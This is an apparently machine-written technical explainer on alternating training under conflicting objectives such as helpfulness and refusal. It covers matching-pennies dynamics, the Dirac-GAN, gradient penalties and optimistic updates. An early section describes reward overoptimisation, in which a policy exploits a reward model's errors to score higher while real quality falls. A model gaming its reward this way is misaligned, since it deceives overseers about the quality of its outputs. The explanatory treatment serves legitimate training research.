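# Alternating training on conflicting alignment objectives: when it settles, cycles, drifts or is exploited

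## What alternating training is and how it can end

Alternating training means repeatedly switching between updates on one objective, or to one model, and updates on another. A developer might use it on a chatbot that should answer more of the ordinary requests it gets and refuse more of the dangerous ones. The developer trains the model for a hundred updates on helpful answers, then for a hundred on refusals, and repeats. Training on helpful answers makes the model more willing to explain how to stop a frozen program, and perhaps also how to make a nerve agent. Training on refusals makes it less willing to do either. Excessive refusal is a well-known problem. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reprints a 2023 exchange in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude 2.1 declined to say how to "kill" (stop) Python processes on a server. Lambert attributes this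 partly to deployment settings, not to training alone.

Many training methods work this way. Some runs settle on a stable balance. Others oscillate, cycle or drift toward one side, and in some, one model learns to score well by fooling another.

### Terms from model training

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, written θ. An objective is whatever the training should improve, and a loss L(θ) turns it into a number that falls as the model improves. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight went up a little. A gradient step moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

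θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where η is the step size. The turn length is the number of gradient steps on one objective before the switch to the other.

In reinforcement learning, researchers call the language model a policy, a probability distribution π over possible answers to a prompt. A reward model is a second model that scores each answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a language model to follow requests, then collect human judgments about which of two answers is better and train a reward model on them, and finally train the policy to score well on the reward model.

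The reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, so developers usually subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's answers away from those of a frozen reference model π₀. The policy then maximises

reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π log(π/π₀)

and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers and the policy shifts to 80–20, the KL term is about 0.19. At 99–1 it is about 0.64.

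### Conflict and compromise

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in practice. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected separate human comparisons for each. A reward model trained mainly for one quality did much worse than chance at judging the other. Training on both kinds of data largely fixed this, and larger models handled the mixture better. Combining the objectives still seems to reduce performance somewhat. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, found that reward models with a combined objective often did worse than models with a single one. They also found neurons that promote one behaviour while suppressing the other.

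Two objectives conflict when a small gradient step that improves one worsens the other. This happens when the inner product of their gradients, the sum of the products of matching entries, is negative. For example, if a model with two weights has a helpfulness gradient of (2, 1) and a refusal gradient of (−1, 1), the inner product is 2·(−1) + 1·1 = −1, so the objectives conflict. A step of size 0.01 on helpfulness alone lowers the helpfulness loss by about 0.05 and raises the refusal loss by about 0.01.

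A single step can reduce both losses even when the objectives conflict in this sense. If the developer adds the two gradients to get (1, 2) and steps against the sum, the helpfulness loss falls by 0.04 and the refusal loss by 0.01. But if helpfulness gets nine-tenths of the weight, the combined step raises the refusal loss.

Measured conflicts tend to be about as strong as the one in this example, or milder. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the gradient of a customer's task with the gradient of a safety objective. The cosine between them, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, is 0 for a right angle and −1 for exact opposition. It was 0.02 when the customer's data was clean, −0.05 when a quarter of it was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. Even the last figure is far from −1, so a direction that improved both objectives still existed. But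 small conflicts can add up over a long run, and they may be common. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports negative inner products between task and safety gradients in a large fraction of steps during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model.

A compromise is a point where no small change improves both objectives. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard condition, called Pareto criticality, which requires that some weighted sum of the gradients equals zero, with non-negative weights that add up to one. Suppose a model has a single weight θ, a helpfulness loss of (θ − 1)² and a refusal loss of (θ + 1)². Equal weighting gives a minimum at θ = 0, where both losses are 1. If helpfulness gets three-quarters of the weight, the minimum moves to θ = 0.5, where the helpfulness loss is 0.25 and the refusal loss is 2.25. Every point between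 −1 and 1 is a compromise under some weighting, so training can reach a compromise that nobody would want. In a large network, there may also be a much better compromise too far away for small steps to reach.

### Three arrangements

The simplest arrangement has one set of weights and two losses, as in the chatbot example. *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses it to stop a customer's fine-tuning data from undoing a model's refusals. It repeatedly alternates between a number of steps on safety data and a number on the customer's data. When steps are small and turns are short, this comes close to ordinary training on one combined loss, in which each objective counts in proportion to its share of the steps. Such training keeps lowering the combined loss, so it should not cycle, and any back-and-forth comes from switching between the objectives.

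When two learners train together, each has its own weights and its own loss, and each loss depends on what the other learner does. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) work this way: one network produces images while another learns to spot the fakes. So does RLHF when developers keep retraining the reward model; Bai and colleagues updated both it and the policy roughly every week. In general, no single quantity falls with every step of both learners, so nothing guarantees that they settle. The order of updates matters too. In alternating training, a learner responds to the other's latest update, while in simultaneous training both respond to the previous one (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025, *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*).

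The remaining arrangement pairs a policy with a penalty weight that training also adjusts. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, describe a family of such methods. With one safety requirement, the policy maximises

helpfulness reward + λ · (safety reward − required minimum) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

and after each policy update the training procedure changes λ. It raises λ if the average safety reward falls short of the minimum and lowers it, never below zero, if there is room to spare. λ is one number and not a model, yet it behaves like a second learner, because its updates lower the very quantity that the policy's updates raise. A method that looks like one model with two goals can therefore circle in the way two opponents do.

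### Five possible endings

| Ending | What happens | What a training chart shows |
|---|---|---|
| Settling | The weights reach a point and stay near it | The curves flatten and stay flat if training goes on |
| Forced swing | Long turns drag one model back and forth | A sawtooth in time with the turns, one loss falling while the other rises |
| Rotation | Two learners with opposed losses circle | Two waves, one lagging the other, which persist however small the steps |
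| Drift | Training moves one way and does not return | One loss creeps upward turn after turn |
| Exploitation | One learner scores well through the other's errors, and the intended goal suffers | The learner's own score climbs while an independent measure falls |

Longer turns make a forced swing larger. For the earlier losses (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)², a step size of 0.05 means that each step closes a tenth of the distance to the current objective's best point. With turns of one step, θ ends up moving between about −0.05 and 0.05. The range grows to ±0.48 with ten-step turns and ±0.99 with fifty-step turns, where each turn undoes nearly everything the previous one did. Because a forced swing shrinks when the turns are shorter, shortening them is an easy way to tell it from rotation.

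Drift can be hard to see when the loss on each objective rises and falls as training alternates, because each turn seems to repair the damage from the last. Comparing the loss at the same point in successive turns can reveal it. Huang and colleagues saw the loss on safety data rise steeply over training when safety got only a small share of the steps.

Exploitation is harder to see because the learner's own score looks excellent. In RLHF it usually takes the form of overoptimisation, in which the policy scores higher on the learned reward but satisfies the true preference less well. Bai and colleagues looked for this by splitting their preference data in half and training a reward model on each half. They trained the policy against one model and checked it with the other. The two scores agreed well until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores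 than the other. This check probably misses some cases, since two reward models trained on the same kind of data can make the same mistakes.

A single reversal on a chart is weak evidence of a cycle. In the typical overoptimised run Lambert describes, the training reward keeps climbing while real quality rises, peaks and declines. Nothing in the process brings quality back up, so this is not a cycle, though the quality curve alone might look like half of one. Noise and oscillations that are fading out also produce reversals. In a true cycle, the whole system returns to an earlier state more than once. A single measure returning is not enough, because a chatbot's refusal rate can return to 30 percent while the model refuses a different set of requests.

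### Matching pennies

The standard small example of rotation is a children's game in which two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails. If the pennies match, Even wins Odd's penny, and if they differ, Odd wins Even's. The game is zero-sum, meaning whatever one player gains, the other loses.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium in this game, because one player would always gain by switching. The only equilibrium is for both to pick heads half the time. If either player favors one side, the other can take advantage of it. For example, if Even shows heads 75 percent of the time, Odd can always show tails and win half a penny per round on average.

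Both players now learn by small gradient steps. Even's lean toward heads is x, which runs from −1 (always tails) to 1 (always heads), and Odd's is y. Even wins xy on average and Odd wins −xy, so gradient steps move x in proportion to y, and y in proportion to −x. When Odd leans toward heads, Even follows. Odd then moves to tails to get away, Even follows again, and so on. In the limit of very small steps, x² + y² changes at the rate 2xy − 2xy = 0, so the players circle the equilibrium forever at a constant distance.

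Cycling occurs under many learning rules. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a broad family of them in continuous time, for zero-sum games whose equilibrium gives every action a positive probability. It proves that almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This property, called Poincaré recurrence, is a good formal definition of a cycle.

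It is less clear how far the result applies to language models. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model learns to match human judgments, not to lower the policy's score, so the two are not playing a zero-sum game. Some alignment methods do fit. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) cites a line of work that models learning from human feedback as a two-player zero-sum game between language models.

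### The average model and the last one

Over one full circle, the two players' leans average to zero, which is the equilibrium. Much of the theory of learning in games relies on this kind of averaging. The average iterate (the average of all strategies visited in training) converges to equilibrium under a wide range of learning rules, while the last iterate (the strategy after the final update) may keep moving. Nan and colleagues prove that taking turns improves the error, which then shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T rounds, but this result, too, is about the average iterate.

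An average over iterates works well for computing good poker play when the strategy can be stored as a table of probabilities, but it is much less useful for deploying a language model. Li and colleagues note that the deployed model corresponds to the last iterate, and if training was cycling, its quality depends on where in the cycle the developer stopped.

Shipping the average instead would mean storing every past model and running all of them, which *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) rules out as prohibitive for large language models. Averaging the weights into one network takes much less storage and compute, but the result need not behave like the average of the networks' outputs because, as *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* (2021) explains, two networks with very different weights can compute similar functions. Weight averaging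 may work when all the networks have similar weights, so it is more plausible for one model that changes only slightly as it alternates between two datasets than for two opponents whose weights cycle over a wide range.

The alternative is to make the last iterate converge, usually with damping, meaning any added term or rule that makes oscillations shrink over time. A common choice is a pull toward a reference policy, much like the KL penalty. But with a fixed reference, the players reach only the equilibrium of the penalised game, as Savcı (2026) points out in *GARIP*. Savcı instead lets the reference follow the running average of past play, and proves that the last iterate then converges if it starts near the equilibrium. For one class of games, Cai and colleagues give a general recipe that turns convergence of the average into convergence of the last iterate. Each player's payoff must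 be linear in its own strategy and in the joint strategy of its opponents. That holds for the probabilities in matching pennies, but not for the weights of a neural network.

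## A GAN with two parameters

The learners in matching pennies circled in the limit of very small steps. Real training takes steps of finite size, and their size and order affect whether two learners circle, spiral outward or settle. We can work out these effects by hand for a generative adversarial network with only two parameters.

A GAN, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, has two networks, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that looks for fakes. The discriminator scores real and generated images. Its training pushes the scores of the two groups apart, while the generator's training pushes them together. Ideally, the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones, and the discriminator gives them all the same score because there is no difference left to detect.

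### The Dirac-GAN

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces this game to one parameter on each side. Every real data point is the number 0, and the generator always outputs the same number, θ. The discriminator gives a number x the score ψx, so its parameter ψ is the slope of a line through zero. A high score marks x as fake. The paper calls this the Dirac-GAN, after the Dirac distribution, which puts all its probability on a single point.

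The loss is f(θψ) plus a constant, where f is a fixed increasing function. The discriminator's steps raise it and the generator's steps lower it. The simplest choice, f(t) = t, gives L = θψ and two short update rules with step size h:

generator: θ ← θ − hψ

discriminator: ψ ← ψ + hθ

This game is matching pennies without the restriction that each player's value lie between −1 and 1. Goodfellow's original loss uses f(t) = −log(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which gives the same motion near the equilibrium at half the speed. With either loss, the only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0, where the generator's output matches the data and the discriminator gives every input the same score.

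Suppose the generator starts at θ = 1 and the discriminator starts flat, with slope ψ = 0. As long as θ is positive, each discriminator step makes the slope steeper, and a steeper slope pushes θ down faster. The slope stops growing only when θ reaches 0, so the discriminator pushes hardest when the generator's output is perfect. θ then overshoots to the negative side, and the slope begins to fall. When the slope returns to 0, θ is near −1 and the same thing happens in reverse.

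Starting the generator on the target, θ = 0, helps only if the discriminator's slope is also zero. At θ = 0 the gradient of the loss with respect to that slope is zero, so the discriminator's update leaves the slope unchanged, and any nonzero slope then pushes the generator off the target.

### Simultaneous and alternating steps

With simultaneous steps, both parameters move on the basis of the old values. Writing the new values with a prime,

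θ′² + ψ′² = (θ − hψ)² + (ψ + hθ)² = (1 + h²)(θ² + ψ²)

The cross terms −2hθψ and +2hθψ cancel, but the two terms in h² do not. With h = 0.2, each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1.04. After 100 steps, the squared distance has grown about 50-fold and the distance about sevenfold.

*Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) explains this geometrically. The ideal path is a circle, and a simultaneous step follows the tangent, which always leads slightly outside it. Smaller steps reduce this error, but it is still outward. At h = 0.02, it takes 1,000 steps to go as far around the circle, and the distance from the centre still grows by about 22 percent. *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (2025) proves that simultaneous updates fail on this game for every schedule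 of non-negative step sizes, even when the two players use different ones. If the sizes are α and β, a step multiplies areas in the (θ, ψ) plane by 1 + αβ, which is never less than 1. The paper's remedy is therefore to take some steps backwards.

With alternating steps, the generator moves first and the discriminator responds to its new value:

θ′ = θ − hψ, ψ′ = ψ + hθ′

This small change removes the outward spiral. The first rule gives θ − hψ = θ′, so

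θ² + ψ² − hθψ = θ(θ − hψ) + ψ² = θθ′ + ψ²

Replacing θ by θ′ + hψ turns the right-hand side into θ′² + ψ(ψ + hθ′), which is θ′² + ψψ′. Finally, replacing ψ by ψ′ − hθ′ gives

θ′² + ψ′² − hθ′ψ′

which is the expression at the start with primes added. Alternating steps therefore conserve θ² + ψ² − hθψ exactly. Points with the same value of this quantity form an ellipse that is nearly a circle. From a start at θ = 1 and ψ = 0 with h = 0.2, the distance from the equilibrium stays between about 0.95 and 1.05 forever, and one lap takes about 31 steps.

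Bailey and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of parameters and for learners with different step sizes, h₁ and h₂. In the Dirac-GAN, the conserved quantity becomes θ²/h₁ + ψ²/h₂ − θψ, so larger steps for one learner only stretch the ellipse. Mescheder and colleagues also found that giving the two networks different learning rates did not bring the Dirac-GAN to its equilibrium.

### Reading the motion from eigenvalues

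Larger systems rarely have a conserved quantity, so the usual tool is the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each new value responds to a small change in each old value. Its rows are (1, −h) and (h, 1) for simultaneous steps on θψ, and (1, −h) and (h, 1 − h²) for alternating steps.

An eigenvalue of the Jacobian is a number λ for which some direction v satisfies Jv = λv, so a step multiplies v by λ. A rotation leaves no ordinary direction unchanged, so its eigenvalues are complex numbers a + bi, where i² = −1. The size of an eigenvalue, √(a² + b²), is the factor by which deviations from the equilibrium grow or shrink per step, and its angle is how far each step turns them. Training that starts close enough to the equilibrium will converge to it if every eigenvalue there is smaller than 1 in size, and will generally move away if any is larger than 1.

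With h = 0.2, simultaneous steps have eigenvalues 1 ± 0.2i, with a size of √1.04, or about 1.02, and an angle of 11.3 degrees. Alternating steps have eigenvalues of about 0.98 ± 0.199i, with a size of exactly 1 and an angle of 11.5 degrees, so a full turn takes about 31 steps, as before.

Mescheder and colleagues also cover longer turns, with n₁ generator steps followed by n₂ discriminator steps. The eigenvalues are

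λ = 1 − α²/2 ± √((1 − α²/2)² − 1), where α = √(n₁n₂) · h · f′(0)

and f′(0) is the slope of f at zero, which is 1 in the linear game. Up to α = 2 both eigenvalues have size 1. Beyond that, one of them is larger than 1 and the orbit flies apart. In the linear game a learner's gradient does not change during its own turn, so n steps of size h amount to one step of size nh. With h = 0.2, turns of nine steps each give α = 1.8 and a bounded orbit, although the ellipse is very elongated. With turns of eleven steps, α is 2.2 and the distance eventually grows about 2.4-fold every round.

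Shortening the turns makes the ellipse rounder, but it doesn't bring the orbit any closer to the equilibrium. A forced swing would have shrunk.

When the eigenvalues have size exactly 1, the Jacobian alone does not determine whether training converges. For the linear game, the conservation law rules out convergence. For other choices of f, Mescheder and colleagues prove that θ² + ψ² stays constant in the limit of tiny steps, and in their simulations alternating training ran in stable cycles with no sign of convergence.

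The "non-saturating" generator loss is an exception. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it because it gives stronger gradients early in training, and many GANs use it. On the Dirac-GAN it produces the same eigenvalues as the ordinary loss, but the supplement to *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* proves that it converges when the steps are vanishingly small. The distance to the equilibrium shrinks only in proportion to 1/√t, so cutting it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as long. Simultaneous steps of any fixed size still fail to converge.

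### Damping with a gradient penalty

What the Dirac-GAN lacks is a force that flattens the discriminator. A gradient penalty supplies one. It adds a cost for how steeply the discriminator's score changes as its input changes. Here that steepness is just ψ, so the cost is (γ/2)ψ², where γ sets the strength. The discriminator's update becomes

ψ′ = ψ + hθ′ − hγψ

and the orbit turns into an inward spiral. The Jacobian of the alternating steps now has rows (1, −h) and (h, 1 − h² − hγ). The product of its two eigenvalues is its determinant, 1 − hγ. As long as the path still rotates, the two have equal size, so that size is √(1 − hγ). With h = 0.2 and γ = 0.5 this is √0.9, or about 0.949. The distance shrinks by about 5 percent a step on average, and less than a fifth of it is left after one lap.

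The penalty acts only on the discriminator, but the generator also settles because rotation keeps turning the generator's error into discriminator slope, which the penalty removes.

Increasing the penalty γ speeds up convergence only up to a point. In the limit of small steps, Mescheder and colleagues give the eigenvalues of the combined motion as −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²). These eigenvalues describe the speed of the motion rather than the result of one step, so a negative real part means decay and a nonzero imaginary part means rotation. In the linear game, the rotation disappears at γ = 2. With alternating steps of size 0.2, the slowest part of the error then shrinks by about 13 percent a step. At γ = 5 it shrinks by only 4 percent, because the discriminator is so flat that it hardly moves the generator.

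The order of the steps still matters. Simultaneous steps add an outward error, which a moderate penalty overcomes only if γ is larger than h. With h = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, simultaneous steps spiral outward while alternating steps spiral inward.

Unlike a KL penalty toward a fixed reference, this penalty doesn't move the equilibrium, because it is zero at ψ = 0. The target slope of zero also matters. WGAN-GP, a popular alternative, pulls the discriminator's slope toward 1, and Mescheder and colleagues found that it does not converge on the Dirac-GAN. Adding random noise to the real and generated data does converge with the original GAN loss. Near the equilibrium, noise of variance σ² has the same effect as a penalty of strength σ²/2.

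The data set in this example is a single point, so the result may not carry over to other data. Nagarajan and Kolter had already proved that unpenalised GANs converge locally when the data spread out over the whole space, under some further conditions. Mescheder and colleagues argue that convergence can fail when the data fill only a thin slice of the space, as natural images probably do, because the loss then does not control the discriminator's slope in directions that lead off the slice. They prove that the penalty makes general GANs converge locally. The proof assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly, that the discriminator can detect any deviation, and that training starts near the equilibrium with small enough steps. Networks that generate real images may not meet these conditions.

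### Correcting each step with a prediction

The other main approach keeps the loss and changes the step. A simultaneous step goes wrong because it follows the direction at its starting point, so using the direction a little further along the path can help.

The extragradient method does this by taking a trial step, measuring the gradients there, and applying them from the original point. Take θ = 1 and ψ = 0 again, with h = 0.2. The trial is an ordinary simultaneous step, which leads to (1, 0.2), at a distance of 1.02. There, the generator's rule gives a change of −0.2 × 0.2 = −0.04 and the discriminator's rule gives a change of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Applied from the original point, these changes lead to (0.96, 0.2), at a distance of 0.98. In Bailey and colleagues' picture, the step now resembles a chord that cuts inside the circle.

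Each extragradient step on this game multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 − h² + h⁴, which is below 1 for any step size h between 0 and 1, but every step needs two rounds of gradient calculations.

The optimistic method avoids most of that cost by guessing the next gradient from the last two. If the gradient has just changed from g₋₁ to g, the method assumes that it will change by the same amount again and uses g + (g − g₋₁), or 2g − g₋₁. On the linear game this gives

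θ′ = θ − h(2ψ − ψ₋₁), ψ′ = ψ + h(2θ − θ₋₁)

where the subscript marks the values one step earlier. For step sizes up to 0.5, the larger eigenvalue has a squared size of (1 + √(1 − 4h²))/2. At h = 0.2 the distance shrinks by about 2 percent a step, slightly faster than with the extragradient method.

| Update rule, with h = 0.2 and a start at θ = 1, ψ = 0 | Size of largest eigenvalue | Distance after 100 steps |
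|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.020 | 7.1 |
| Alternating | 1 | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Extragradient | 0.981 | 0.14 |
| Optimistic | 0.979 | 0.12 |
| Simultaneous, penalty γ = 0.5 | 0.970 | 0.05 |
| Alternating, penalty γ = 0.5 | 0.949 | 0.006 |

The comparison depends on the step size h. The shrinkage per step is about h²/2 for both predictive methods and about γh/2 for alternating steps with the penalty. At h = 0.02, these are 0.02 percent and 0.5 percent. Prediction therefore gives little damping when steps are very small, as they often are in fine-tuning, but it needs no change to either learner's objective. Li and colleagues' work on RLHF with a safety requirement uses optimistic updates.

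A related trick is negative momentum. Ordinary momentum adds a fraction of the previous movement to each step, which speeds up the training of a single model. Negative momentum subtracts a fraction instead, which counteracts the circling. Shugart, Wang and Altschuler (2026), in *Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization*, note that on this game it works only if the players alternate, since with simultaneous updates every setting diverges. When the players alternate with h = 0.2 and subtract half of the previous movement, the distance shrinks by about 0.6 percent a step. They also prove convergence for all smooth games in which each player's own loss is convex, or bowl-shaped. In these games, the squared gradient, averaged over all the iterates, falls in proportion to 1/T after T steps. This result does not require averaging the models, but the proof does not show that the last model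 is good.

### When two learners rotate

The same calculation gives a test for rotation between any two learners. Near an equilibrium with one parameter each, and with small steps, their motion is approximately

rate of change of θ = −pθ + aψ

rate of change of ψ = bθ − qψ

Here p and q measure how strongly each learner returns to the equilibrium by itself, while a and b measure how each responds to the other. The eigenvalues are

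−(p + q)/2 ± √((p − q)²/4 + ab)

Rotation occurs exactly when the expression under the root is negative, which requires a and b to have opposite signs. In the Dirac-GAN, a is −1 and b is 1.

An interaction with b = −a is called antisymmetric. Every zero-sum game has this form when both players use the same step size, because one player's loss is the negative of the other's. Such an interaction always causes rotation if p and q are equal. If they differ enough, the damping prevents rotation, as in the Dirac-GAN when γ ≥ 2.

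When b = a, the interaction is symmetric, so ab cannot be negative and there is no rotation. This happens when both parameters follow the gradient of a single loss, which is why one model trained on a weighted sum of objectives does not circle. But symmetry doesn't guarantee that training settles. If both learners lowered θψ, the parameters would move away from zero in opposite directions.

Many pairs of learners are neither partners nor strict opponents. In ordinary RLHF, a and b could have any sign for the policy and the retrained reward model, so one would have to measure them.

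For networks with many parameters, the test splits the Jacobian of the joint motion into a symmetric half, (J + Jᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric half, (J − Jᵀ)/2, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. The real parts of J's eigenvalues, which govern growth and decay, lie between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the symmetric half. The antisymmetric half limits the size of the imaginary parts, which govern rotation. A purely symmetric Jacobian produces no rotation, and a purely antisymmetric one produces rotation without growth or decay. When neither half is zero, the exact eigenvalues depend on both. In the Dirac-GAN, for example, a penalty of γ = 2 stops the rotation without changing the antisymmetric half.

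Strong rotation requires small steps even when there is enough damping for training to converge. With simultaneous updates, the step size must stay below 2r/(r² + s²) for an eigenvalue with real part −r and imaginary part s. If s is ten times r, this limit is about a hundredth of what it would be without rotation.

### What taking turns guarantees by itself

Many practitioners use neither prediction nor a penalty and simply alternate. In the linear game this keeps the orbit bounded, which is already enough to make the average iterate converge. Summing the generator's rule over T steps gives

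average of ψ = (θ₀ − θ_T)/(hT)

where θ₀ and θ_T are its first and last values. On the orbit above, the numerator never exceeds about 2, so the average slope is at most about 10/T. After 1,000 steps it is within 0.01 of zero, even though the current slope is still swinging between about −1 and 1. The same formula holds for simultaneous steps, but there θ_T grows exponentially and takes the average with it.

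Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization*, state the bound on the orbit for any payoff that is linear in each player's parameters, provided the parameters can take any value. The step size must stay below 2/σ, where σ is the largest factor by which the payoff matrix stretches a vector. For the Dirac-GAN, this limit is α = 2.

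In some games with built-in damping, each player's own loss curves upward with strength at least μ. If L bounds how fast the gradients change, the difficulty of the game depends on κ = L/μ. Near the equilibrium, the number of steps needed grows with κ² for simultaneous updates but only with κ for alternating ones. For κ = 100, the guaranteed rates imply that halving the last iterate's distance to the equilibrium takes roughly 28,000 simultaneous steps or 140 alternating ones. When only one player has such damping, as in the penalised Dirac-GAN, both methods still converge at a steady percentage per step if the matrix that couples the players is non-singular, meaning that it sends no nonzero vector to zero.

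Games played with probabilities are harder to analyse because a probability cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1. When a step would cross one of these boundaries, the algorithm moves the strategy back to the nearest valid point, which breaks the conservation law. Nan and colleagues (2025) proved the 1/T rate for the average iterate when the game has an equilibrium that gives every action a positive probability, or when play starts close to an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, they observed that the path at first keeps hitting the boundary and loses energy, a quantity much like the conserved one above. It then settles into a cycle that no longer touches the boundary, and the error of the average falls in proportion to 1/T.

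Nan, Kroer and colleagues (2026), in *AltGDA Achieves Global O(1/T) Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games*, remove both conditions. Their theorem, which they checked in the proof assistant Lean, covers every zero-sum game with finitely many actions and every starting point. It bounds the duality gap, the total that the two players could gain by each switching to a best reply. After T rounds with step size η, the gap for the average strategies is at most 15/(2ηT). However, η has to be small if the equilibrium uses some action very rarely, or if an unused action is almost as good as the ones in use. In rock-paper-scissors the theorem allows a step size of at most about 0.07, so guaranteeing a gap of 0.01 takes about 11,000 rounds.

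The same paper shows that averaging is necessary here by giving a game with two actions per player in which the last iterate's gap stays away from zero, whatever the step size.

*Optimal Alternating Regret for Online Learning and Games* (Tao and Zheng, 2026) presents a learning rule designed for alternation. The rule is a variant of Hedge, a standard method that shifts probability exponentially toward actions with low past losses, and it gives extra weight to the loss the learner has just seen. If each player has at most d actions, the average strategies in a zero-sum game approach equilibrium at a rate of (log d)/T, where T is the number of rounds. When the players' interests are not strictly opposed, the record of joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium at the same rate. This is a weaker condition, under which neither player would gain on average by committing in advance to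 one fixed action.

Alternation can also determine whether the last iterate converges, if the learning rule includes a prediction. Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, study a family of methods behind several strong poker programs. For each action, a regret-matching learner totals how much better that action would have done than the learner's actual play, then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. Predictive versions count the latest result a second time as a forecast of the next one, much as the optimistic method does. Nguyen and colleagues give the forecast half weight. They prove that, with alternating updates, the strategies themselves converge to a single equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. The proof gives no rate for the last iterate, but the smallest gap reached so far shrinks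 at least as fast as 1/√T.

They then construct a game in which the order of updates determines whether the learners converge. It is rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action that is always worse than the others. Both learners start by giving each action a probability of one quarter. Under simultaneous updates, the payoffs against the fourth action push both learners to probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 on the original three. Neither plays the fourth action again, but their strategies remain identical to each other, and their duality gap never settles below 1/√3, or about 0.58. Under alternating updates from the same start, the learners converge to a probability of one third on each of the original actions.

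Giving the forecast half weight also seems to matter. In three games selected for the comparison, Nguyen and colleagues tried a smaller weight in each (0.0001, 0.01 and one third), always with alternating updates. With these weights, the last iterate was still oscillating widely after a billion rounds, while half weight brought the gap down to the limit of numerical precision.

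## GANs that generate images

An image GAN has far more weights than the Dirac-GAN and learns from thousands of pictures, so its training might not circle in the same way. Theory predicts damping for some kinds of data and almost none for others. Measurements on trained networks show rotation, usually with enough damping for training to settle.

### Damping from the data

Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, proved that an ordinary GAN with very small simultaneous steps converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium. The proof needs four conditions:

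- At the equilibrium, the generator reproduces the data distribution and the discriminator gives all real data a score of zero.
- The function f in the loss has a nonzero slope at zero and curves downward there.
- If the networks' errors have no curvature in some direction, they are completely flat in it, so moving that way leads to another equally good equilibrium.
- Every generator near the equilibrium produces outputs in exactly the region that the real data occupy.

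In the notation of the two-learner test, the generator has no damping of its own (p = 0), because a discriminator that scores everything zero gives it no reason to prefer one output to another. All the damping comes from the discriminator. If the discriminator has one parameter ψ and gives x the score D(x), its damping is

q = −2f″(0) · (average of (∂D/∂ψ)² over the real data)

where f″(0) is the curvature of f at zero. This damping vanishes if f is a straight line, as in the Wasserstein GAN, a popular variant. It also vanishes if changing ψ has no effect on the scores of real data, as in the Dirac-GAN, whose only data point always scores zero.

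One of the paper's examples compares the original GAN loss with the Wasserstein loss. The real data are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the generator multiplies noise from the same distribution by a factor a, and the discriminator gives x the score wx². The equilibrium is a = 1 and w = 0. With the original GAN loss, the eigenvalues at the equilibrium are about −0.05 ± 0.33i, so the path spirals inward and its distance from the equilibrium shrinks by about 60 percent on each lap. With the Wasserstein loss, the eigenvalues are ±0.67i, and the path is a closed loop that never reaches the equilibrium.

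Nagarajan and Kolter therefore add a penalty to the generator's loss, proportional to the squared length of the discriminator's gradient. This pushes the generator toward outputs that would no longer change the discriminator in training. The penalty doesn't move the equilibrium, and with it both conventional and Wasserstein GANs converge locally under similar conditions. But the theorems don't cover training that starts far from the equilibrium or show that a suitable equilibrium exists.

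### Why images are a hard case

Natural images probably break the fourth condition, because they fill only a thin slice of image space and a small change to the generator can move its output off that slice. As Mescheder and colleagues argue, the loss does not control the discriminator's slope in the directions that lead off the slice, so it gives no damping there.

A slice with some thickness gives some damping, though it may be very little. Suppose the data form a bell curve around 0 with standard deviation s, the generator has the right shape but the wrong centre, and the discriminator is again a line through zero. With the original loss, the damping is proportional to s². For s = 1, the error falls by 97 percent per lap, and simultaneous updates converge for step sizes up to 2. For s = 0.1, the error falls by only 3 percent per lap, and the largest usable step size is 0.02. Mescheder and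 colleagues cite earlier measurements of such weak damping in a GAN trained on narrow clusters of points arranged in a circle.

### Rotation in trained networks

Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, looked for rotation in GANs trained on numbers drawn from two bell curves, handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They used two losses, the non-saturating loss and WGAN-GP.

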